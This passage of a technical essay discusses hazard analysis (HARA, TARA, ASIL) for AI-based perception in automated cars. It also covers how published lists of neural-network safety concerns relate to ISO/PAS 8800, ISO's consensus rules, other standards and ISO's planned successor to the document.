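Fraunhofer IKS considers the project's methods transferable to other kinds of transport. The four steps can be transferred because they don't depend on rails, and so can most of the list. The architecture that Zeller describes would also be familiar to a car engineer. Cameras and lidar feed both learned and conventional detectors, and monitors check for unfamiliar objects.

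The 1% target does not carry over to cars, because it relies on obstacles being rare. If a train meets a person on the track once in five years, a 1% failure probability means it fails to detect one person every 500 years. A car that has to stop for five pedestrians a day would miss one every 20 days.

The decision to set attacks aside does not carry over either, because anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign that many cars will pass. Concept drift should also be reassessed, since an authority can change what a road marking means without changing its appearance. Certification also differs. Thomas and Conrad note that railway standards do not yet include guidance on approving AI, whereas the car industry has begun to write some.

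### Severity, exposure and controllability

A car project with 22 open concerns still has to decide where to begin. The usual tool for setting priorities is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of ISO 26262. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, set out its three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
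- Exposure describes how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. E1 is less than once a year for most drivers, E2 a few times a year, E3 once a month or more, and E4 almost every drive. E0 means that the situation is practically inconceivable.
- Controllability describes whether the driver or others at risk can still prevent harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

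The severity, exposure and controllability ratings together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for the standard's table, which is to add the three numbers. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A hazard with a lower sum, or a zero on any scale, needs no ASIL.

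From automation level 3 upwards, where the driver no longer has to watch the road, controllability will generally rise to C3. Only severity and exposure then distinguish one hazard from another:

| With C3 | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 | A | B | C | D |

*SaSeVAL* (2021) contains a complete example. An automated car should warn its driver of road works and hand back control, but the warning fails. Workers could die (S3), drivers meet road works fairly often (E3), and a driver who is not supposed to monitor the road cannot be expected to intervene (C3). The three ratings add up to 9, so the safety goal gets ASIL C.

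Although the arithmetic is exact, its inputs are imprecise. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises the exposure scale because engineers can rate either how often a situation occurs or what share of driving time it takes up. If a car passes a school for 20 seconds of every 40-minute trip, the situation is rated E4 by frequency but E2 by duration, since the standard's guidance uses E2 for less than 1% of operating time. For a fatal and uncontrollable failure, E4 gives ASIL D and E2 gives ASIL B.

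Two groups may rate the same hazard differently, and one group may rate it differently on two occasions. Khastgir and colleagues attribute much of this variation to experts' differing mental models. Developers also have a commercial incentive to choose lower ratings, because higher levels make development considerably more expensive. A second team could check the first team's assumptions, but the researchers consider this too slow and costly for the industry. Instead, they wrote rules for rating severity and controllability and tested them in a workshop with international safety experts. The rules reduced the variation, though the researchers had to adjust them afterwards, and any gap in the rules still leaves room for personal interpretation.

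Engineers can use statistics to rate exposure. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) mentions a catalogue of driving situations with exposure classes, published by the German car industry association. It also helps to write the situation down in detail. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models perform a HARA, describes each case in eleven fields, including manoeuvre, road layout, speeds and other road users. A computer then derives the ASIL from the three ratings, so two raters who reach different levels can see which rating caused the difference.

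### Rating five limitations

A 2026 hazard analysis of camera-based perception applied HARA to the five limitations that Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger had listed: lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. It combined HARA with threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), its security counterpart in ISO/SAE 21434. In a TARA, engineers list what an attacker could target, such as the camera images. They rate how feasible each attack is and how much damage it would do, then combine the two ratings into a risk value. They then decide whether to reduce the risk, accept it or handle it another way.

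The two methods ranked some limitations differently. Lack of robustness was rated critical, and attacks on sensor data or on the network's behaviour were rated high risks that call for strong measures, such as adversarial training or combining several sensors. Lack of plausibility had a fairly low impact on safety but a higher one on security, because an attacker may insert something that makes no sense in the scene but that the network still treats as real.

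The researchers assigned all the ratings themselves, without accident data or a panel of experts, and they name this as the main weakness of their analysis. The ratings therefore have no measure of agreement, and another team might have ranked the limitations in a different order.

An invented pair of HARA ratings for a highly automated car shows how much depends on the scenario that a rater has in mind:

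| | Lack of robustness | Lack of plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event | In heavy rain, the car fails to stop for a pedestrian on a crossing | The network reports a pedestrian floating above a motorway, and the car brakes hard |
| Severity | S3 | S2 |
| Exposure | E3 | E4 |
| Controllability | C3 | C2 (the driver behind can often react) |
| Sum and level | 9, ASIL C | 8, ASIL B |

Nothing in the left-hand column is specific to robustness, even though robustness looks more serious here. If the network misses the pedestrian because its training data contained too little rain, the limitation is poor generalisation, and all three ratings stay the same. HARA rates what the car does and where, whatever the cause. Exposure doesn't separate the two limitations either, since it measures how often the car meets a pedestrian on a crossing in heavy rain, not how often the network fails there.

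A HARA alone can therefore rank dangerous situations but not the limitations that lead to them. To rank the limitations, engineers would also have to test how often each one leads to the dangerous event. A low rating also does not justify ignoring a limitation, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* showed for components rated QM.

### Whether a lack of explainability is a hazard

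Lack of explainability is even harder to rate. A tool that explains a network's decisions doesn't change the network's weaknesses, so the car behaves the same on the road with or without it. Because no hazardous event results from the missing explanation, a rater has no severity, exposure or controllability to assess.

The 2026 analysis acknowledges that a lack of explainability is not directly hazardous, but includes it because opacity makes failures harder to trace, limits safety validation and makes stealthy attacks harder to detect. A rater could trace opacity to an eventual collision caused by a flaw that engineers overlooked, but every opaque component that could contribute to a collision would then receive the collision's rating.

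TARA suits this limitation somewhat better, since an attack that nobody can trace is more useful to an attacker. The analysis rates explainability gaps as a medium security risk. For safety, it makes more sense to treat a lack of explainability as a reason to trust the other evidence less, as Bosch's 2020 definition did with its black-box traits.

The train project shows what a requirement for explainability might look like. Zeller describes a test that computes which regions of an image most influenced the track detector and measures how much they overlap with the actual track. A network that relies on the trees beside the track to find it would score badly, even if its output were accurate. A related technique checks whether a network has learned concepts such as "human on rail", but Zeller notes that there is no clear guidance on interpreting the scores or setting thresholds.

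### Using a rating to set a threshold

The Landscape's weakest point is the choice of thresholds. A hazard analysis can supply part of what is missing, but an ASIL alone cannot, because it prescribes a degree of rigour and doesn't specify a permitted miss rate for a pedestrian detector. Thomas and Conrad think a single learned component may reach only something like QM or a first level of integrity, so the rest of the required integrity has to come from the architecture around it.

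ISO 21448 offers a more direct method. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that engineers can use the severity, exposure and controllability classes from ISO 26262, but then set acceptance criteria, such as an upper limit on crashes per distance travelled. Dividing that limit by the frequency of the dangerous situation gives the maximum acceptable probability that the car behaves hazardously in that situation.

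Suppose the criterion allows at most one crash of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, and the situation occurs every 1,000 kilometres. If every failure there leads to a crash, the car may fail in at most one of 100,000 such situations. A camera network that misses one person in 100 is then acceptable only if another part of the system catches 999 of every 1,000 people the camera misses. A lidar detector that misses one person in 1,000 overall may not achieve this, because fog affects both sensors and they will tend to miss the same people. The requirement should therefore apply to the lidar's miss rate among people the camera has already missed.

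## How the lists reach safety standards: ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and others

Companies can ignore a published catalogue more easily than a standard that their customers or an approval authority expect them to follow, so it matters whether any of the lists were included in one. In the abstract of their 2024 article, Abrecht and colleagues write that safety concerns have already inspired upcoming standards such as ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's document on the safety of AI in road vehicles. In the body of the article, they express only the hope that the concerns can be considered in such standards. ISO published the document in December 2024, five months after the journal accepted the article.

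### Traces of Bosch's list

Both lists of concerns appeared early enough that they could have influenced ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Willers and colleagues posted the first nine concerns in January 2020, and ISO registered the project on 10 September 2021. The revised list of fourteen appeared in September 2023, eleven months before the draft went to a vote.

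The list could also have reached the standard through KI Absicherung, the German project that organised its safety argument around the concerns. The project had a subproject for contacts with standards bodies, and Germany has a national committee on AI in vehicles that corresponds to ISO's working group. Abrecht and colleagues made their claim before the standard was public, which suggests that they or their colleagues knew something about the draft. But no public record shows that anyone took the list to the committee. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* credits the text to experts from 17 countries without naming them, and the standard's foreword names only the committee.

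The committee named the documents it set out to harmonise, and Bosch's list is not among them. The original proposal, ISO's *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, mentions annexes of ISO 21448 and of ISO/TR 4804, a report on automated driving, as well as ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI and functional safety in any industry. The introduction to the finished text, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), names much the same documents. The committee could still have used research papers without mentioning them there. The bibliography might show whether it did, but ISO's free preview leaves it out.

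Shared vocabulary doesn't establish whether the lists influenced the standards. No clause or annex has "safety concern" in its title. Bosch and ISO/PAS 8800 both use "output insufficiency", but both build on ISO 21448, which may explain the shared term. The proposal's phrase "safety-related properties and risk factors" closely resembles the scope of TR 5469, quoted in Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023) as "properties, related risk factors, available methods and processes".

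The closest resemblance to Bosch's list is in clause 6.7, which contains a cause-and-effect chain and a set of "root cause classes". Bosch also looks for the causes behind insufficiencies. However, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* does the same, and ISO's introduction uses the term "causal model", so the resemblance may come from that paper instead. Elsewhere the standard describes properties such as robustness, an approach that Abrecht and colleagues contrast with their own when they discuss the list of five insufficiencies. Bosch's claim is plausible, since a list can inspire a standard without being recognisable in its text, but there is no independent evidence that the committee worked from Bosch's list.

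### How ISO reaches consensus

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification (PAS), which a committee can publish when the market urgently needs guidance and a full International Standard is still some way off. The current rules are in ISO/IEC (2026), but the committee worked under earlier editions that may have differed in detail. The voters are national standards bodies, and those that commit to active participation are called P-members. A simple majority of those voting can start a PAS.

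A working group of experts then writes the text. The wider committee can comment on successive drafts until it agrees on the technical content, though ISO (2020) describes this stage as optional. The committee for ISO/PAS 8800 seems to have used it, because the header of a marked-up version from August 2024 still has the old label "CD", for committee draft.

At this stage the committee must respond to every comment, and the secretariat sends the compiled comments to the members. The aim is consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Consensus also requires trying to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not require unanimity.

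The committee's leaders decide whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If one expert insists that leakage between training and test data needs its own requirement, and nobody else agrees, the leaders can record the objection in the minutes and carry on. If a large part of the car industry maintained the same objection, the leaders would have to try in good faith to resolve it. Should they fail, the work could still go ahead, because sustained opposition is not a veto under the rules, although the objectors could appeal.

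The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues used a numerical rule to determine whether the experts agreed. ISO instead relies on the leaders' judgement during drafting and normally uses numerical rules only for the final votes. The advantage of ISO's procedure is that objectors can get the wording changed, whereas a Delphi panel mostly rates statements that someone else has written. The disadvantage is that outsiders see only the final wording.

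The final ballot on a PAS lasts eight weeks. According to ISO, the one for ISO/PAS 8800 ran from 21 August to 16 October 2024. A PAS needs a simple majority of the P-members voting. An International Standard needs two-thirds of them, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count.

Suppose 12 P-members vote yes, 8 vote no with technical reasons and 5 abstain. Abstentions don't count, so 60% of the valid votes are in favour and the text passes as a PAS. It would fail as an International Standard, which needs at least two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against. A PAS therefore requires less agreement than a full standard. It also expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

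ISO's project page shows that the text moved to publication the day after the ballot closed, but gives no vote count. Anything beyond editorial changes would have required another ballot. The draft and the published version have the same clause titles and page numbers at least up to the start of the clause on data.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in safety-related systems of production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is broader than ISO 21448 because it also covers systems such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. It concentrates on machine learning but, according to ISO, does not cover specific methods such as deep neural networks in detail. An engineer looking for a list of DNN weaknesses would still need one of the catalogues.

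Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain when each standard applies. An "AI system" may contain a trained model and ordinary software that prepares the model's input or processes its output. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the model and the AI system as a whole, while ISO 26262 still covers the ordinary software. ISO 21448 also applies if the vehicle relies on complex sensors such as cameras.

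The work begins with AI safety requirements. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists what ISO/PAS 8800 requires at this stage. Engineers must describe the inputs that the system should handle, and trace each refined requirement either to a safety requirement from outside the AI system or to a possible cause of an insufficiency. They must also explain why the requirements are sufficient. If the AI system meets the requirements for only some inputs, the engineers must report this to the team responsible for the larger system. For example, a detector that works only in daylight might still be acceptable if the vehicle team restricts the ODD to daylight.

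Next, engineers choose and justify the type of model, the architecture around it and the development methods. They must also examine how the computers used in development differ from the one in the car. A team that does this properly should notice when a network is too slow on the car's chip, even if its catalogue has no separate entry for efficiency.

The clause on data covers a dataset from safety analysis through requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Safety analysis takes up about six of the fifteen pages. For example, engineers would first ask what could happen if the dataset contained too few wheelchair users. They would then set a minimum number and variety of images, plan the recordings, and collect and label the images. During verification, they would check the dataset against the requirements, and during validation, they would check whether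 the images are suitable for the roads on which the car will drive. They would then keep the dataset up to date as wheelchairs and streets change, as part of maintenance.

Engineers also use test results in a safety analysis of the whole AI system. In the process Skoglund and colleagues describe, engineers who find an error first assess its effect on safety, then look for its root cause in the requirements, data or model, and finally decide how to prevent, detect or control it. They can adapt established techniques, including HAZOP, on which CV-HAZOP is based.

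Engineers combine the evidence in an assurance argument, which they must re-evaluate periodically while the cars are on the road. The clause on operation covers collecting field data, evaluating new risks, and retraining and re-approving the model. If the fleet's data showed that the detector kept mistaking electric scooter riders for pedestrians, the manufacturer would assess the danger and might limit the function until a retrained network passed the tests.

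### The fourteen concerns beside the clauses

The table pairs each of Bosch's concerns with the closest part of ISO/PAS 8800. The matches are based on the titles of the clauses and annexes and on published descriptions of their content.

| Bosch's concern | Nearest part of ISO/PAS 8800 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | 9.5.3, refining the description of the inputs | Clear |
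| Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | 11.4.4, dataset requirements; 11.4.8, dataset validation | Clear |
| Distributional shift over time | 14.7 and 14.8, field data and continuous development | Clear |
| Leakage in the development cycle | 11.4.5, dataset design; 15.6, principles for training and evaluation | Doubtful: no title mentions keeping datasets separate |
| Insufficient labelling quality | 11.4.6 and 11.4.7, dataset implementation and verification | Probable |
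| Susceptibility to data biases | 11.4.3, dataset safety analysis; Annex D, properties | Clear |
| Domain mismatch | 11.4.8, dataset validation; 12.5.5, virtual and physical testing | Partial |
| Idiosyncrasies of training | 10.4 and 10.5, development measures; 15.6 | Probable |
| Uncertainty quantification challenges | 9.5.2, requirements "to manage uncertainty" | Doubtful: possibly a different kind of uncertainty |
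| Brittleness | 12.5.3, test methods; Annex D | Clear |
| Incomprehensibility | 12.4, specific challenges to testing | Doubtful: no title of its own |
| Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | 9.5.1, the need for refined requirements; 12.5.7, safety validation | Partial |
| Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | 6.7.3, classifying errors by safety impact; 12.5.6, safety-related performance | Clear |
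| Unknown predictions for rare cases | 12.4; 14.7, field data | Partial: no title mentions rare cases |

The entry on uncertainty may use the word in two senses. Bosch's concern is that a network's confidence values may be wrong, while Clause 9.5.2 may be about how sure engineers can be that the network meets its safety requirements. If so, a team could manage the uncertainty described in the clause without addressing the network's confidence values.

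Leakage is the most worrying of the doubtful matches because it undermines evidence for the other requirements. Good dataset design should prevent it, but engineers are less likely to overlook it if a catalogue lists it separately than if they have to infer it.

Most of the concerns plausibly fit under at least one clause, but this is weak evidence of influence, because any document that follows a network from requirements to operation has to cover data, testing and changes in the world. The 22 concerns from the driverless train project would probably fit the same clauses about as well. An unusual choice shared by both documents, such as Bosch's separation of shifts over time from mismatches that exist at release, would be better evidence, but the clause titles contain nothing so distinctive.

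Some parts of ISO/PAS 8800 have no counterpart on Bosch's list. Clause 15 covers confidence in the software tools used to train models, since a bug in such a tool could make a network faulty even with good data and labels. Clause 14 includes preventing misuse in the field, which is outside the scope of Bosch's list. A team that uses both documents should therefore check the mapping in both directions.

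### How the other standards list weaknesses

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compared nine standards and regulations before they carried out the hazard analysis described in the previous section. Their table shows which of the five limitations from Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger each document covers:

| Document | Date in their table | Limitations covered |
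|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028, trustworthiness of AI | 2020 | Generalisation, explainability, robustness |
| ISO/SAE 21434, vehicle cybersecurity | 2021 | Robustness |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Generalisation, plausibility, robustness |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2022 | Generalisation, efficiency, robustness |
| ANSI/UL 4600, safety of autonomous vehicles | 2022 | All five |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029, robustness of neural networks | 2022 | Robustness |
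| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | Generalisation, explainability, robustness |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Generalisation, explainability, robustness |

The date given for ISO/PAS 8800 is wrong. The committee was still writing the document in 2022, and the first edition came out in December 2024. The entry also conflicts with the paper's own text, which says the document addresses explainability.

Pavlitska and colleagues also write that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions DNNs. This is misleading for ISO 21448, even if the exact term is missing. Simkin's slides list its Annex D.2 under the title "Implications for Machine Learning", and the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 cites the same annex of the 2022 edition as a source of its concepts. Pavlitska and colleagues' own table lists ISO 21448 as covering insufficiencies of machine learning.

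The paper does not define how much a document must contain for the table to mark it as covering a limitation. A single sentence on robustness could get the same mark as a chapter with test methods. The table is useful for finding documents to read, but a team cannot conclude from it that following ANSI/UL 4600 addresses all five limitations.

The documents also list weaknesses for different purposes. ISO 21448 treats them as part of a chain of events that leads to hazardous behaviour, so engineers look for the conditions that trigger them. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, UL 4600 lists specific problems, including adversarial attacks and non-determinism (the same input may not always produce the same output), and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A developer who uses UL 4600 would thus have to explain why such a problem does not make the vehicle unsafe.

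TR 5469 sorts AI by how a system uses it and by how far existing safety standards suffice for it. For the simplest class, engineers can apply a standard such as ISO 26262 unchanged. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts much of the report to road vehicles but does not explicitly adopt the classes.

According to Pavlitska and colleagues, TR 5469 also defines six properties for automotive camera perception: specifiability, generalisation, domain shift, robustness, diversity and confidence. They report six model properties from ISO/PAS 8800: robustness, generalisation, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. The TR 5469 properties are closer to Bosch's list, since specifiability, domain shift and confidence each have an obvious counterpart among the fourteen concerns. If Bosch's ideas did reach ISO/PAS 8800, they might have come through TR 5469, but TR 5469 could equally have taken these well-known problems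 from the research literature.

A technical report may contain only information, so the six properties are not requirements. In May 2024, ISO and IEC registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a collection of examples with the same main title as TR 5469. It is planned as a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

### Who breaks down the vehicle's risk target?

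The main published criticism of ISO/PAS 8800 is that it presupposes a target for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate, that somebody has already derived from the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* makes this criticism and describes how BMW developed a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. ISO 21448 calls for deriving such a target but, according to the paper, is vague about how to do it.

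An example from the framework shows what the missing step involves. A car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect them. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. To allow for the limited sample, the engineers estimate the probabilities of a miss as p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

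p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 90,000. Testing the combined system without looking inside it would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters.

Engineers can also use the formula in reverse. Suppose the car may fail to brake for at most 2 in 100,000 pedestrians, and the radar misses 1 in 1,000 and the lidar 2 in 1,000. The camera and its network may then miss at most about 6 in 1,000. ISO/PAS 8800 starts from this kind of figure.

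Fog would again undermine the assumption that the misses are independent. If it blinds two of the sensors in one of every 10,000 encounters, the original system's failure probability rises about tenfold, and no improvement in the third sensor can offset this. Someone with a view of the whole vehicle has to find such common causes, and the team that trains the camera network may not be able to.

The ISO working group appears not to have published a reply. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards because it belongs to the engineering of the whole vehicle. That is reasonable for a document about AI components, but it does not address the objection that the other standards do not specify a method either. The duty to report unmet requirements helps a little, because it lets the vehicle team correct a target that proves unrealistic.

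Hawkins, who belongs to the British committee that follows the ISO work, had shown a possible way to break a vehicle-level target down into a requirement for the network two months before BMW's criticism appeared. In the vehicle analysis, engineers first set a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and convert it into an acceptable probability of missing any one of them. They then consider how often the camera takes a picture, how many detections the car needs before it acts, and how long it takes to stop. In the example, the network must therefore detect stop signs correctly in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

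Hawkins gives neither the permissible number of misses nor the calculation that leads to 95%, so the example illustrates the method without showing that the figure is right. The wording also allows a network to meet the requirement and still miss too many signs. Suppose the car passes 500 signs per 1,000 miles and may miss one of them, or 0.2%. If all signs appear in the same number of frames, a network that detects 95 of every 100 signs in every frame and the other 5 in none meets the requirement, but it misses 5% of the signs, 25 times the limit. An additional requirement for each sign, such as a minimum number of detections before the car has to brake, would rule out such a network.

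The requirement on false detections has a similar difficulty. It appears to allow the network to report a non-existent stop sign in up to 1% of frames, which at 20 frames per second is up to one false sign every five seconds on average. Such a network would be usable only if later components ignored isolated detections, so the 1% limit can't be assessed without considering the rest of the car.

### Early applications

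ISO/PAS 8800 may also not apply to a component that needs it. Its guidance covers AI technologies to which engineers have assigned safety requirements, and ISO 26262 gives none to a component rated QM. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, analyzes such a case in a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways while they remain responsible for the car. If the perception system wrongly classifies the road as suitable, the function may switch on where the driver still needs to steer.

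The Qualcomm engineers rated unintended activation QM under ISO 26262. Their separate ISO 21448 analysis found a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2, possibly caused by a learning problem in the network. They therefore required different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is on a suitable road. In the usual table, S2 and C2 give QM only if exposure is no higher than E2. At E3 the same hazard would be ASIL A, which is another reason not to rely on the QM rating alone.

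Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, a battery fire. A simple monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. Because the monitor is ordinary software, engineers can develop it under ISO 26262.

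For the network, the researchers compiled their own list of three "AI concerns". They took a table of sensor faults and safety measures from ISO 26262, assigned each measure to the monitor or the network, and worked out which faults remained for the network to handle. The three concerns are detecting failures during operation, finding constant errors with test patterns, and responding to input outside the valid range. The list uses "concern" in yet another sense, to mean a task for an assessment, whereas Bosch uses it to mean a source of weaknesses.

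The RISE list is much shorter than Bosch's, but readers can retrace how the researchers made it. Skoglund and colleagues discuss the quality and age of the training data separately. Bosch's list would have added little on sensor faults, and the RISE list would be of little help with a pedestrian detector. These limits suggest that companies using ISO/PAS 8800 will still need lists for particular applications and may write their own if no published one fits.

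### A successor in several parts

ISO is already replacing ISO/PAS 8800. It marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026 and has dropped a plan to publish the new version as further publicly available specifications. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards, which will have to pass stricter votes than publicly available specifications do. Part 1 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will cover definitions and concepts, and Part 2 will cover general requirements.

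Another project, a technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases, began on 2 June 2026. The report could include examples of how to derive a target for a camera network, but a technical report cannot make the method a requirement.

Part 1 will define the vocabulary for the whole series, so the committee could use it to settle how "concern", "property" and "root cause" relate. Part 2 will apply to any AI technology, and later parts will cover specific methods such as machine learning. A list of DNN weaknesses would fit best in one of those later parts. If the committee includes such a list, it could cite the catalogues it draws on so that readers wouldn't have to infer their influence from clause titles.
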